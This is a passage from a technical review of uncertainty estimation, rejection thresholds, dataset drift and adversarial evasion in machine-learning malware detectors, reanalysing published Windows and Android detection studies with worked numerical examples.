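These results don't show how many of the 363 files the detectors got wrong. A detector may correctly label a file from a new family as malicious and still be uncertain about it. Rejecting the file would then alert an analyst to a new threat without correcting an error.

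New families are also so rare that even a good score would flag mostly other files. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the 363 files from new families and 10% of all the others. About 290 of the roughly 20,250 flagged files, or 1.4%, would then come from new families. That is eight times their share of the whole test set, but an analyst would still open about 70 flagged files for each one from a new family.

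Some of the same researchers later looked for disagreement inside the network as well as in its final predictions. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) run a file through a dropout network several times and record the output of every layer. For each layer, they take the largest cosine distance between any two runs, which measures how far the outputs differ in direction. Ordinary distance was misleading in their test with images of handwritten digits, because unfamiliar images produced smaller outputs, which lay closer together even though their directions varied more. They report that adding the layer scores to the usual ones improved detection of unfamiliar data in images, text and malware. The method works with an existing dropout network.

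### How much the scores overlap

The 2021 study compares the uncertainty of correct and wrong predictions only in plots, and reports no failure AUROC or other measure of how much the two overlap. Yumlembam and colleagues object that the study did not compare its uncertainty scores with a simple threshold on the predicted probability.

The overlap can be measured for EMBER files from their own results. They averaged the calibrated probabilities of boosted trees and an ensemble of ten neural networks, then rejected every prediction whose confidence fell below a threshold. The files were split randomly into training and test sets, so this test has no drift.

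| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 281,026 | 27,478 | 308,504 |
| Label wrong | 96 | 1,400 | 1,496 |
| Total | 281,122 | 28,878 | 310,000 |

The rule rejected 94% of the errors and 9% of the correct predictions, which cut the error rate from 0.48% on all files to 0.034% on accepted files. These decisions have a failure AUROC of 0.92 if ties count as half, compared with 0.72 for DeepDrebin in its first six months on recent Android apps. Yet only about one in 20 rejected files had been misclassified. Correct predictions were so much more common than errors that rejecting 9% of them meant rejecting 27,478 correctly classified files.

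How the researchers chose the threshold contributed to this workload. They maximised the harmonic mean of the share of correct predictions accepted and the share of errors rejected. This treats rejecting 1% of the correct predictions (about 3,100 files) much like accepting 1% of the errors (15 files). A defender with few analysts would choose a less strict threshold and accept more errors. The researchers' threshold accepted 96 errors, of which 77 were missed malware.

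The ensemble's uncertainty scores did worse than the combined probability. With predictive entropy, expected entropy or mutual information, the rule accepted at least 233 errors and at most 270,107 correct predictions. This may be because these scores came only from the neural networks, while the boosted trees also helped decide the label.

### Target and realised false positive rates

Like a rejection threshold, the probability threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate has to come from earlier data. Nguyen and colleagues say that previous malware studies either chose this threshold on the test files or did not explain their method. Choosing it on the test files guarantees the desired rate there, but a defender can't do that in practice. Researchers should instead set the threshold on validation files, apply it to the test files and report the resulting false positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues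 found that choosing the threshold on the test files could misstate the detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms.

Their score for a detector combines its detection rate with a penalty for exceeding the target:

$$C = \text{detection rate} - \frac{\max(\text{realised rate} - \text{target rate},\, 0)}{\text{target rate}}$$

A detector that finds 90% of malware with an actual false positive rate of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%. If the target was 0.01%, the same detector scores −9.1, because it raises 11 times as many false alarms as the defender planned for.

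When detectors are very weak, the score can rank one that finds no malware above one that finds some. At a target of 0.01% on EMBER2018, logistic regression with an ordinary threshold labelled every file benign and scored zero. The versions with an uncertainty term found a little malware but exceeded the target, so they scored between −7.6 and −0.2. The researchers concede that the "best" detector in this case was equivalent to having no antivirus software.

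Low false positive rates also require many files. To set a threshold for a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1,000 false alarms, a defender needs about a million benign files. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a result is unreliable if the size of the test set times the false positive rate is below 100. For SOREL-20M at a rate of 1 in 100,000, this product is 42, so their headline result is unreliable by their own rule.

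### A threshold that depends on uncertainty

Nguyen and colleagues use uncertainty to adjust each file's probability before they apply the threshold. In the simplest of their three versions, $\bar p$ is the average probability, $u_{epis}$ is the mutual information and $u_{alea}$ is the expected entropy:

$$p_{adj} = \bar p + \alpha_1 u_{epis} + \alpha_2 u_{alea}$$

The detector labels the file malicious if $p_{adj} \geq \tau$. This is the same as giving each file its own threshold:

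$$\bar p \geq \tau - \alpha_1 u_{epis} - \alpha_2 u_{alea}$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.96$, $\alpha_1 = -0.2$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. All five members give one file a probability of 0.97, so its mutual information is zero and the detector labels it malicious. Four members give another file 1.00 and the fifth gives it 0.85. The average is again 0.97, but the mutual information is about 0.07 bits, which lowers the adjusted value to about 0.956. This is below $\tau$, so the detector labels the file benign.

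The researchers choose the coefficients on validation files. They adjust one coefficient at a time to maximize the detection rate at the target false positive rate, and repeat this until the result stops improving. As a safety margin, they aim for 90% of the permitted false positive rate. The second version replaces each uncertainty with an exponential function of it, and the third uses different coefficients for high and low probabilities.

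This adjustment still gives every file a label, so it is not rejection. If it relabels an uncertain alarm as benign, no analyst sees the file.

EMBER2018 has no separate validation set, so the researchers used five-fold cross-validation for the boosted trees, scoring each fifth of the training files with models trained on the other four.

| Target rate | Threshold | Realised rate | Detection rate | Combined score |
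|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same for all files | 1.81% | 88.1% | 0.08 |
| 1% | With uncertainty | 1.49% | 86.8% | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | Same for all files | 0.155% | 69.5% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | With uncertainty | 0.139% | 68.9% | 0.30 |
| 0.01% | Same for all files | 0.008% | 48.9% | 0.49 |
| 0.01% | With uncertainty | 0.009% | 51.4% | 0.51 |

At the two higher targets, the uncertainty term reduced both false alarms and detections, and the combined score rose because the false alarms came closer to the target. A slightly stricter ordinary threshold would also have reduced both. Showing that uncertainty improves the ranking of the files would require comparing detection rates at the same realised false positive rate. At the lowest target, the detector with the uncertainty term found about 2,500 more malicious files and raised nine false alarms instead of eight.

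Across all detectors and targets, each of the three versions improved the combined score by a statistically significant amount, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.025.

### The rise from 0.69 to 0.80

The study's best-known result is that the detection rate on SOREL-20M rose from 0.69 with previous methods to 0.80, at a realised false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of this gain came from averaging five neural networks. The next table converts the published rates for the ensemble into numbers of false alarms:

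| Method | Detection rate | False alarms among 2,834,441 benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, same threshold for all files | 80.22% | 12 |
| Ensemble, simplest uncertainty term | 80.46% | 15 |
| Ensemble, exponential version | 80.43% | 17 |
| Ensemble, separate coefficients | 80.41% | 13 |

The ensemble alone accounts for about 11.2 points of the 11.5-percentage-point gain. The best uncertainty term adds 0.24 points, or 2% of the total. With it, the detector catches about 3,300 more malicious files but also raises three more false alarms, so part of the increase may reflect a looser threshold. The actual false-alarm rates in the table are between four and six in a million, about half the headline rate.

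The type of model mattered far more than the uncertainty term. At the same target, the ensemble of boosted trees detected only 9.9% of the malware, and adding the uncertainty term raised this to at most 10.8%.

### Uncertainty thresholds when the data change

A rejection threshold has the same gap between target and realised rates. If a defender sets $t$ to reject 5% of validation files, it may reject more than 5% of newer files, which overloads the analysts. It may also reject fewer if the detector is overconfident about the newer files, and more errors then go unnoticed.

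Herzog and colleagues reset $t$ each month from recent scores, which can bring the workload back to the target. The error rate on accepted files is much harder to monitor. Yumlembam and colleagues achieved a rate of 0.034%, at which a defender would have to label about 290,000 accepted files to find 100 errors. Resetting $t$ does not restore this error rate if drift has made more of the confident predictions wrong.

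### Newer Windows files

Yumlembam and colleagues also tested their EMBER-trained detector on BODMAS, a collection with malware from August 2019 to September 2020. Its accuracy was 99.23%, compared with 99.51% on EMBER. They concluded that there was no dataset shift, but the error rate rose by more than half, and high accuracy cannot rule out a change in the files' features. A separate test on packed programs, whose code is compressed or encrypted, did produce a large shift.

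The benign files in BODMAS also make it a weak test of change over time. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) note that these files date from as early as 2007, so many may be older than the EMBER training files. If they need BODMAS to study drift, they plan to use only benign files from the same period as the malware.

Alharbi and Syed's main proposal is a test on EMBER2024, which covers September 2023 to December 2024. Its Windows portion has 2.34 million training files from the first 52 weeks and 540,000 test files from the last 12. They would calibrate a detector on the last weeks of the training period and use conformal rejection to flag individual files. They would then measure how many of the rejected files the detector had mislabelled, because a defender needs to know this to judge the analysts' workload.

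The researchers have published only their plan so far. It uses the score of a single model, without ensembles or dropout. The drift may be small, since the EMBER2024 paper reports that its boosted trees withstood several weeks of change. Half of the test set is malicious, so the researchers also plan to repeat part of the analysis with more realistic proportions, including one malicious file for every 55 benign ones.

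### Votes from a language model

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, replaces the members of an ensemble with repeated answers from a large language model. His system, MAGMA, works as follows:

1. It translates a program's functions into assembly instructions and into more readable code resembling the language C.
2. It searches a database of labelled functions for the ones most similar to those in the program.
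3. It gives the same evidence to five copies of the language model Gemma 3, each of which votes "malicious" or "benign". Random sampling of words lets their answers differ.
4. It calculates the entropy of the votes and rejects the file if the entropy reaches a threshold. It also rejects files when the evidence for either label is too weak.

Five votes can produce only three entropy values: 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for four against one and 0.97 for three against two. The copies also share the same weights and evidence, so they can all make the same mistake. Their disagreement measures how sensitive one model's answer is to random sampling, a narrower kind of uncertainty than that measured by disagreement among separately trained networks.

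The entropy did separate errors from correct predictions on average. It was 0.12 for detected malware and 0.14 for correctly labelled benign files, compared with 0.82 for false alarms and 0.86 for missed malware. Stricter thresholds lowered both error rates:

| Entropy threshold | False positive rate | Missed malware | Files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
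| 0.60 or lower | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.8% |

Karbab reports 98.4% accuracy for MAGMA, compared with 97.2% for the best competing detector. But MAGMA's figure matches its error rates at the 0.80 threshold, where it rejects 4.2% of files. The figure therefore seems to exclude the rejected files, while the competing detectors had to label every file. With almost no rejection, MAGMA's error rates imply an accuracy between 95.9% and 96.8%, below the competitor's. MAGMA also needs about 42 seconds per file, compared with 0.8 seconds, so Karbab proposes it as a second check for the roughly 0.1% of files that simpler tools can't settle.

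The evidence on drifted files is limited. Karbab describes a strict chronological split of 40,814 programs, with the oldest 70% in the database and the newest 20% in the test set. But elsewhere the paper says that random sampling with a fixed seed kept the two sets separate, which is hard to reconcile with a split by date. It gives no results by month and none for families missing from the database. The only example of an unfamiliar file is a new variant of the LockBit ransomware, which MalConv labelled benign with 99.2% confidence and MAGMA rejected after its copies disagreed.

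Karbab also claims a 4.2-point improvement in accuracy against evasion attempts, but reports no separate results for files altered to avoid detection. The figure is the same as MAGMA's lead over MalConv on the ordinary test files.

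## Why do some changed files still receive confident predictions?

Most of Li and colleagues' Android detectors gave low entropy to most apps from later years, even though their balanced accuracy fell. At least five causes can produce such confident errors:

- The change never reaches the detector.
- It reaches the detector through a weight that the training data never adjusted.
- The network becomes more confident as it extrapolates.
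- All the members of an ensemble learned the same mistake.
- The correct label changed while the file's features stayed the same.

A remedy for one cause may not work for another. Experiments on malware rarely separate the five causes, so much of the evidence comes from mathematics and from tests on images.

### New features that the detector does not record

A detector that uses Drebin features has a fixed vocabulary of them, which engineers usually compile from the training apps. If a new app calls a system function outside the vocabulary, the extraction software ignores the call. Suppose an app from 2014 and one from 2016 have the same 60 vocabulary features, and the newer app also makes five calls outside the vocabulary. Both apps become the same row of zeros and ones, so each network in an ensemble gives them the same probability, and the networks disagree equally about both apps, however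 many networks there are. Better priors and distance measures can't help either, because the distance between identical rows is zero.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe a collection of 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. To keep information about the future out of training, they built the static vocabulary from 2013 apps alone, which gave 501,525 features. They then removed features that hardly varied, which left 2,390. Their cut-off excludes any yes-or-no feature found in fewer than about one app in 1,000.

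Detectors trained on the 2013 apps did much worse on later ones. With static features, the average F1 score of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, was 91.6% on apps from 2014, 40.3% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7% on apps from 2018 to 2025. Static features nevertheless appeared the most stable when the features of each year's apps were compared with those of 2013. But a comparison based on a 2013 vocabulary measures only how common the old features are, so it misses new ones.

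Detectors that read sequences can also lose information by cutting off long inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepDroid read at most 700,000 instructions per app and Droidetec at most 100,000 function calls, so anything beyond those limits had no effect on the prediction.

Detectors that depended on particular calls could not identify malware whose calls were newer than the training apps. *MaMaDroid* (2017) replaces each call with its package, a group of related functions, because Android gains new functions more often than new packages. This kept accuracy high over several years. But it also makes a new call look like an old one, so it may improve the label without raising the uncertainty. *ActDroid* (2024) leaves static calls out of its combined feature set because they change in almost every update. A detector could also count the calls outside its vocabulary, so that a defender could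 see how much it ignored.

Adding another type of feature can recover some of the lost information. When Kamol and colleagues added features of the function-call graph, which records which functions call which, LightGBM's F1 on apps from 2018 to 2025 rose from 35.7% to 47.9%. This was the best result among several combinations on the test apps. LightGBM also became worse at ranking malicious apps above benign ones, with its AUROC falling from 84.0% to 79.1%. They did not test whether the extra features improve rejection.

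### A feature that was zero in every training file

The vocabulary may include a feature that no training app has, for example because the engineer took the feature list from Android's documentation. The training data can't influence that feature's weight, so the weight's final value depends on the training method.

Logistic regression shows the consequences. Suppose a malicious app has a logit of −6, which gives a probability of 0.0025 and a confident benign label. A new version of the app switches on an unseen feature with weight $w$, so its logit becomes $-6 + w$. The value of $w$ depends on the method:

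- With weight decay, every training step multiplies $w$ by a number slightly below 1. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, that number is 0.99995, and less than 1% of the starting value remains after 100,000 steps.
- Without weight decay, each ensemble member keeps its random starting value. For 10,000 inputs, a common scheme draws starting values with a standard deviation of about 0.014.
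- In a Bayesian posterior, $w$ keeps the distribution that the prior gave it. The table uses a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The table treats the app's other weights as known and gives entropies in bits.

| Treatment | Logit (± standard deviation) | Average probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Feature on, weight decay | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0 |
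| Feature on, ensemble without decay | −6 ± 0.014 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | below 0.001 |
| Feature on, Bayesian posterior | −6 ± 1 | 0.0040 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| Nine such features on, Bayesian posterior | −6 ± 3 | 0.043 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

One new feature makes little difference even in the Bayesian model, because a logit of −6 is so far from zero. With nine new features, the standard deviation rises to 3, and a defender with a threshold of 0.2 bits would reject the prediction. The same nine features would give the ensemble a standard deviation of only 0.042. Adding members to the ensemble would make the estimate of this spread more precise but would not widen the spread.

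MC dropout can't produce the missing spread in predictions either, because its runs share one set of weights and only switch the same small weight on and off. Li and colleagues trained their dropout networks without weight decay, so the weight for a feature that was always zero in training would have kept its starting value.

In this example, the label is still wrong after Bayesian averaging. The prior is symmetric around zero, so the average probability stays below 0.5. The only benefit is that the defender may now reject the prediction.

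### The effect of this spread on accuracy

In a deep network, random weights can also change the label. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that a weight keeps its prior distribution if it never affects the training predictions and the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. This is because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the training labels, and the likelihood does not depend on that weight.

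The main example is a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black. If noise brightens those pixels in a test image, a Bayesian neural network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. A network trained in the ordinary way with weight decay ignores the noise, because training has pushed those weights towards zero.

The result extends to features that always occur in a fixed relation. Suppose every training app that requests a certain permission also calls a certain function, and no other training app does either. The labels determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 2, weight decay gives each feature a weight of 1. A Bayesian model with a prior standard deviation of 1 gives each a weight of 1 ± 0.71, and this uncertainty affects predictions for apps that have one feature without the other.

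To approximate the posterior closely, Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an expensive sampling method. Their Bayesian version of an image network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on unaltered photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, it was 25 points less accurate, at 44% compared with 69%. They also tested a variational network on handwritten digits:

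| Test images | Ordinary training | Variational network | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The variational network treats its weights as independent, so it can reproduce the prior for a single feature that is always zero but not for a combination of features. This limitation protects it from part of the problem.

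A loss of accuracy would matter less to a defender who rejects the affected predictions. But under strong distortion, the Bayesian networks' probabilities were much less well calibrated than those of deep ensembles, and the study does not measure how well the Bayesian networks' uncertainty separated wrong predictions from correct ones. Izmailov and colleagues also argue that a model should not become very uncertain about a slightly changed image that is still easy to recognise. The malware equivalent is a harmless app that adopts nine new system functions. In the one-layer example, the model's uncertainty about this app would rise just as it does for malware with the same initial confidence, and an analyst would have to check both.

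One proposed prior reduces the damage by giving first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training data does not vary. For one network, it raised accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. But it does so by making the network nearly ignore features that were always zero in training, so a new feature would no longer raise the uncertainty that serves as a warning.

The width of the prior matters too. Their Gaussian priors had a standard deviation of 0.1. At that width, the one-layer example would need 900 new features, rather than nine, to reach a standard deviation of 3.

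These experiments used images. The closest evidence from malware is that only two variational detectors in Li and colleagues' study avoided low entropy on most later apps. This would be expected if unseen features kept a wide spread of weights, but Li and colleagues did not trace the entropy to particular features. A direct test would be to take known malware, switch on features that were always zero in training, and measure how the entropy changes under each method.

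### Confidence far from the training data

Li and colleagues' four architectures all use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a network's other operations only add and multiply by fixed weights, the ReLUs divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the same units output zero, so the logit is a linear function of the features.

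Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove that confidence can get arbitrarily close to 100%. Multiplying all of a file's features by a larger and larger number eventually moves the file into a region that it never leaves. In that region the logit changes at a constant rate, so the probability approaches 0 or 1 unless the rate is exactly zero.

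Suppose the logit in such a region is $2 - 0.5c$, where $c$ is the number of times an app calls a certain function. If the training apps make at most ten such calls, their lowest logit there is −3, which is a malware probability of 0.047. A new app with 40 calls gets a logit of −18 and a probability of about 0.00000002, although no training app resembles it. Dividing the logit by a fixed temperature doesn't solve the problem because its magnitude still grows with the number of calls. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because this prediction has high confidence.

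The proof applies only to features that can grow without limit, so it does not cover DeepDrebin, whose Drebin features are only 0 or 1. It could apply to a detector that uses raw counts or file sizes, unless the engineer caps or rescales them. With boosted trees, once a count exceeds the trees' highest cut-off for that count, increasing it further does not change the prediction, so confidence stops rising but does not necessarily fall.

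Adding members to an ensemble helps only if they extrapolate in different directions. Suppose four members have negative slopes and give the app with 40 calls a probability near 0, while the fifth has a positive slope and gives it a probability near 1. The average probability is about 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If all five slopes are negative, the ensemble is as confident as any one network. Hein and colleagues tested their theory on images, not malware.

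### Models that use distance

A distance-aware model becomes less confident as a file moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues give the example of a radial basis function network, which compares a new file $x$ with every training file $x_l$. For two classes, its logit is

$$z(x) = \sum_l a_l\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The weight $a_l$ may be positive or negative, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly a training file's influence fades with distance. As a file gets farther from all the training files, every term approaches zero, so the probability approaches 0.5. If the nearest training file is at distance $r$, the logit's absolute value can't exceed $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $A$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

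For yes-or-no features, the squared distance is the number of features that differ. With $A = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, an app that differs from every training app in at least 63 features must get a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Features outside the vocabulary don't add to this count, and harmless changes count as much as suspicious ones.

Engineers can also make an ordinary network less confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to be uncertain about artificial noise, which also reduced their confidence on some unrelated images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that becomes the most probable as an input moves far from the training data, so confidence in the original classes cannot grow without limit. For malware, the first method would need realistic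 examples of unfamiliar files. These are hard to supply, which is also a problem for prior networks.

*CITADEL* (2025) selects Android apps that are far from familiar data, close to the class boundary or classified with low confidence, has people label them, and retrains the detector on them. Combining the three criteria makes sense because an app can be unfamiliar without being close to the boundary. But better accuracy after retraining would not show that distance from familiar data is a good way to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

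The evidence suggests that distance alone is an unreliable signal. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, the apps that CADE placed closest to a class centre were misclassified twice as often as average. Kamol and colleagues gave CADE 400 new labels a month, but its F1 with static features was only 20.6% on apps from 2018 to 2025. A 2023 system for continual retraining reached 70.5% with the same number of labels. Kamol and colleagues compared whole systems, so CADE's distance measure may not be the only reason for its low F1.

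Other methods look for a change across a whole batch of files. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, cluster Android malware and retrain the classifier when the quality of the clusters suggests drift. This took less computation than retraining at regular intervals, and accuracy was generally within one percentage point. Detecting drift this way could warn a defender that confident predictions have become less reliable, but it does not identify which ones are wrong.

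### Errors that all the members share

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same files, so they may all learn to treat a popular advertising library as a sign that an app is benign. If new malware includes that library, they may all confidently label the malware benign.

Li and colleagues' results on VirusShare suggest that such errors occur in practice. Their DeepDrebin ensemble of ten networks mislabelled 38% of the apps and had an NLL of 3.43. Even if every correct prediction had the maximum possible loss of 1 bit, the wrong predictions would average 7.4 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6% for the true label. If ten probabilities average 0.6%, none can exceed 6%, so all ten networks must strongly favour the wrong label. A minority of extreme errors may account for much of this loss, but those errors require even stronger agreement. The figures don't show whether the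 cause was shared labels, missing features or extrapolation.

Adding more ensemble members of the same kind would mostly repeat the shared errors. Wider priors could produce more disagreement where the training data provides little evidence, but not where it consistently supports a misleading pattern. Measuring a file's distance from the training data would help only if new malware looked unlike the training files.

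Ensemble members that use different features are more likely to make different errors. Kamol and colleagues trained three classifiers on the 2013 apps, one using static features, one using function-call graphs and one using behaviour recorded while an app runs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. In 2024 and 2025, the behaviour classifier disagreed with the other two on about 30% of the apps.

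Kappa can be negative even when most of the labels agree. Suppose two classifiers call every app benign and a third calls 30% of them malicious. Pairs of classifiers agree on 80% of the apps on average, but chance would produce 82% agreement because 90% of the labels are benign. Kappa is therefore about −0.11.

This disagreement increased over time, which makes it a promising rejection score. But Kamol and colleagues did not test whether it identifies errors. When the classifiers disagree, the behaviour classifier may often be wrong, since masking its features slightly improved a combined detector's F1 in several years. A defender who rejected every app the classifiers disagreed on would also have to check at least 30% of all apps.

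### New labels for the same features

Concept shift can also cause confident errors. Suppose 1% of the training apps with a certain set of features are malicious, and a detector correctly gives them a probability of 0.01. Criminals then start to hide malicious code in a part of the app that the features don't cover, and the malicious share rises to 30%. The detector still gives these apps a probability of 0.01, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, although the correct probability is now 0.30, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Any other score calculated only from the features and a fixed model must also stay the same. Li and colleagues recognise this limit and exclude such label changes from the shifts they expect to raise epistemic uncertainty.

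One experiment seems at first to contradict this. Kamol and colleagues looked at apps whose labels had been revised after they were first assigned. For each year, they trained classifiers on apps with stable labels and measured the entropy on other stable apps and on the revised ones. The difference was largest for apps from 2016:

| Features | Mean entropy, stable labels | Mean entropy, revised labels |
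|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.340 | 0.479 |
| Function-call graph | 0.341 | 0.488 |
| Recorded behaviour | 0.555 | 0.669 |

Apps whose labels were revised had higher entropy, probably because they were ambiguous from the start and therefore hard for both the classifiers and the antivirus products to classify. This means entropy can help predict which labels will change. But revising a label doesn't change the app's features, so it can't change the entropy. The difference in entropy nearly disappeared for apps from 2023 to 2025, although few apps from those years had revised labels.

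Adding ensemble members, changing the priors or using a distance-aware model cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. New features can help if the malicious apps differ in a way the old features missed, such as in how they behave when they run, but not if only the antivirus verdict has changed.

The same limit applies to methods that check a batch of files for drift without using labels, such as those in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026).

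Instead of waiting for labels, a defender can send a random sample of accepted files to analysts. If 1% of confident predictions are wrong, a sample of 300 should contain about three errors. If the error rate has risen to 3%, it should contain about nine. At a 1% error rate, nine or more errors would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so finding that many would be strong evidence that the rate had risen.

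## Do evasion attempts raise the uncertainty?

A detector can be confidently wrong about a new file even if nobody has tried to deceive it. An attacker can also search for such errors, and whether the altered file then looks uncertain depends on where the search stops. Suppose a detector gives a malicious app a 0.99 probability of being malicious, and an attacker keeps changing the app to lower that probability:

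| Probability of malware | Label | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Malicious | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | Malicious | 0.72 |
| 0.49 | Benign | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | Benign | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | Benign | 0.08 |

If an attacker stops modifying an app as soon as its label changes to benign, the new prediction has almost the highest possible entropy, and any sensible threshold would reject it. The attacker can avoid this by continuing until the predicted probability of malware falls to 0.01, where the entropy is as low as it was for the original detection. But each change takes work and can break the malware, which gives attackers a reason to stop early.

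Mutual information measures disagreement, but it is only a part of predictive entropy, so at an average probability of 0.01 it is at most 0.08 bits. An attack that makes the average probability low enough defeats all three scores, even if the attacker doesn't know that the defender uses them.

### What the attacker knows

In a transfer attack, an attacker with little knowledge of a detector can train a substitute, alter malware until it evades the substitute, and hope that it also evades the real detector. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version of the Petya ransomware altered to evade a decision-tree model. On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial products, 59 products detected the original and 40 detected the altered version.

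A substitute can be close to the real detector or very different from it. Mimicus, a framework for attacking a detector of malicious PDF documents, grades attackers by whether they know the features, the training data and the type of classifier. An attacker who knows all three can build a near copy.

An attacker with access to the detector itself can calculate how each change to the malware affects the detector's output. *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker has this "perfect knowledge", which includes the model's parameters and training data. The attacker still aims only to get a benign label.

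An attacker who also knows the rejection rule needs a benign label and an uncertainty below the threshold. Researchers call an attack adaptive if they design it around the defence that they are testing. The defender's measure of failure has to change as well. It becomes the share of altered files that the detector both labels benign and accepts:

$$\Pr\big(\bar p(x') < 0.5 \ \text{ and } \ u(x') \leq t\big)$$

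where $x'$ is an altered malicious file. A detector that mislabels every altered file but rejects them all would score zero on this measure, at the cost of the analysts' time.

Attacks also differ in whether they produce working files. Altering a file's features is easier than altering the program itself, but the altered features may not match any program that runs. Doan and colleagues cite an earlier result that the features of working altered files are a subset of those that can be produced by altering features alone. Tests that alter only features are therefore harsher, and a defence that fails such a test may still stop real files.

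### Transfer attacks on 24 Android detectors

Li and colleagues gave the attacker access only to a substitute model, a DeepDrebin network with 160 units in each hidden layer instead of 200. The attacker therefore knew the features and the general design but not the weights. The researchers altered the 1,112 malicious apps in the Drebin test set with two attacks. The stronger one, "max" PGDs+GDKDE, combines several methods that follow the substitute's gradients. The other, mimicry, makes an app's features resemble those of benign apps. The researchers then used obfuscation techniques to turn the altered features into app files, 1,100 for each attack.

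The table gives the range of accuracy across the six methods, from the uncalibrated network to the weighted ensemble.

| Detector | No attack | Stronger attack | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.0–96.6% | 0% | 64.6–69.9% |
| MultimodalNN | 96.8–97.8% | 0% | 84.3–89.6% |
| DeepDroid | 87.3–95.0% | 84.0–93.6% | 82.0–92.8% |
| Droidetec | 98.1–99.2% | 66.0–80.9% | 88.8–96.2% |

The stronger attack made all twelve versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN label every altered app benign. Rejection could still have caught these apps if the detectors had been uncertain about them. Li and colleagues don't report the entropies under attack, but the published losses imply that they were close to zero.

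All the altered apps are malicious, so the log-likelihood loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$. For ten of the twelve detectors it is 33.22, and

$$-\log_2\big(10^{-10}\big) = 33.22$$

Ten different detectors are unlikely to have the same average loss by chance. The software probably replaces any probability below $10^{-10}$ with $10^{-10}$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The largest possible loss for an app is then 33.22, and the average can equal this maximum only if practically every app reaches it. A probability of $10^{-10}$ has an entropy of about 3.5 billionths of a bit, so no usable threshold would reject these apps.

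The other two detectors used temperature scaling, and their results confirm that the losses are in bits. If DeepDrebin gave the correct label the same probability for every app, its loss of 7.015 corresponds to a probability of 0.0077. The Brier score would then be $(1-0.0077)^2 = 0.985$, which matches the published value. With natural logarithms, it would be 0.998. Even after scaling, the average entropy was only about 0.07 bits for DeepDrebin and 0.02 bits for MultimodalNN.

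The ensemble's members can't have disagreed much either, because if ten probabilities average $10^{-10}$, none of them can exceed $10^{-9}$. The attacker had designed the apps to fool a different network, but all ten members, which had different starting weights, confidently classified them as benign.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues describe the result as wrong labels with high confidence and suggest that weak features may be one cause. Yumlembam and colleagues cite the study as evidence that uncertainty can help detect evasion attempts, although Li and colleagues found it ineffective for this.

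Mimicry left more of a signal in the uncertainty, though how much depended on the method. DeepDrebin's ensemble missed 35% of the altered apps and had an average loss of 3.30 bits. Even if every correct detection had the maximum loss of 1 bit, the missed apps would average at least 7.5 bits, equivalent to a malware probability of 0.5% and an entropy of 0.05 bits. The variational network missed 30%, with an average loss of 1.03 bits. Its missed apps therefore averaged at most 3.4 bits, equivalent to a malware probability of 9% and an entropy of 0.44 bits. Unless a few extreme apps distort these averages, an entropy threshold of 0.2 bits would have rejected many of the variational network's errors but few of the ensemble's.

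The stronger attack largely failed against DeepDroid because DeepDroid uses sequences of app instructions, which DeepDrebin doesn't use and the attacker didn't target. Most versions of DeepDroid still lost some accuracy, since the obfuscation changed instructions as a side effect. MultimodalNN also uses instruction counts, alongside permissions, text strings and system functions, yet its accuracy fell to zero. Adding other features evidently doesn't protect a network if changes to the attacked features can still alter its predictions.

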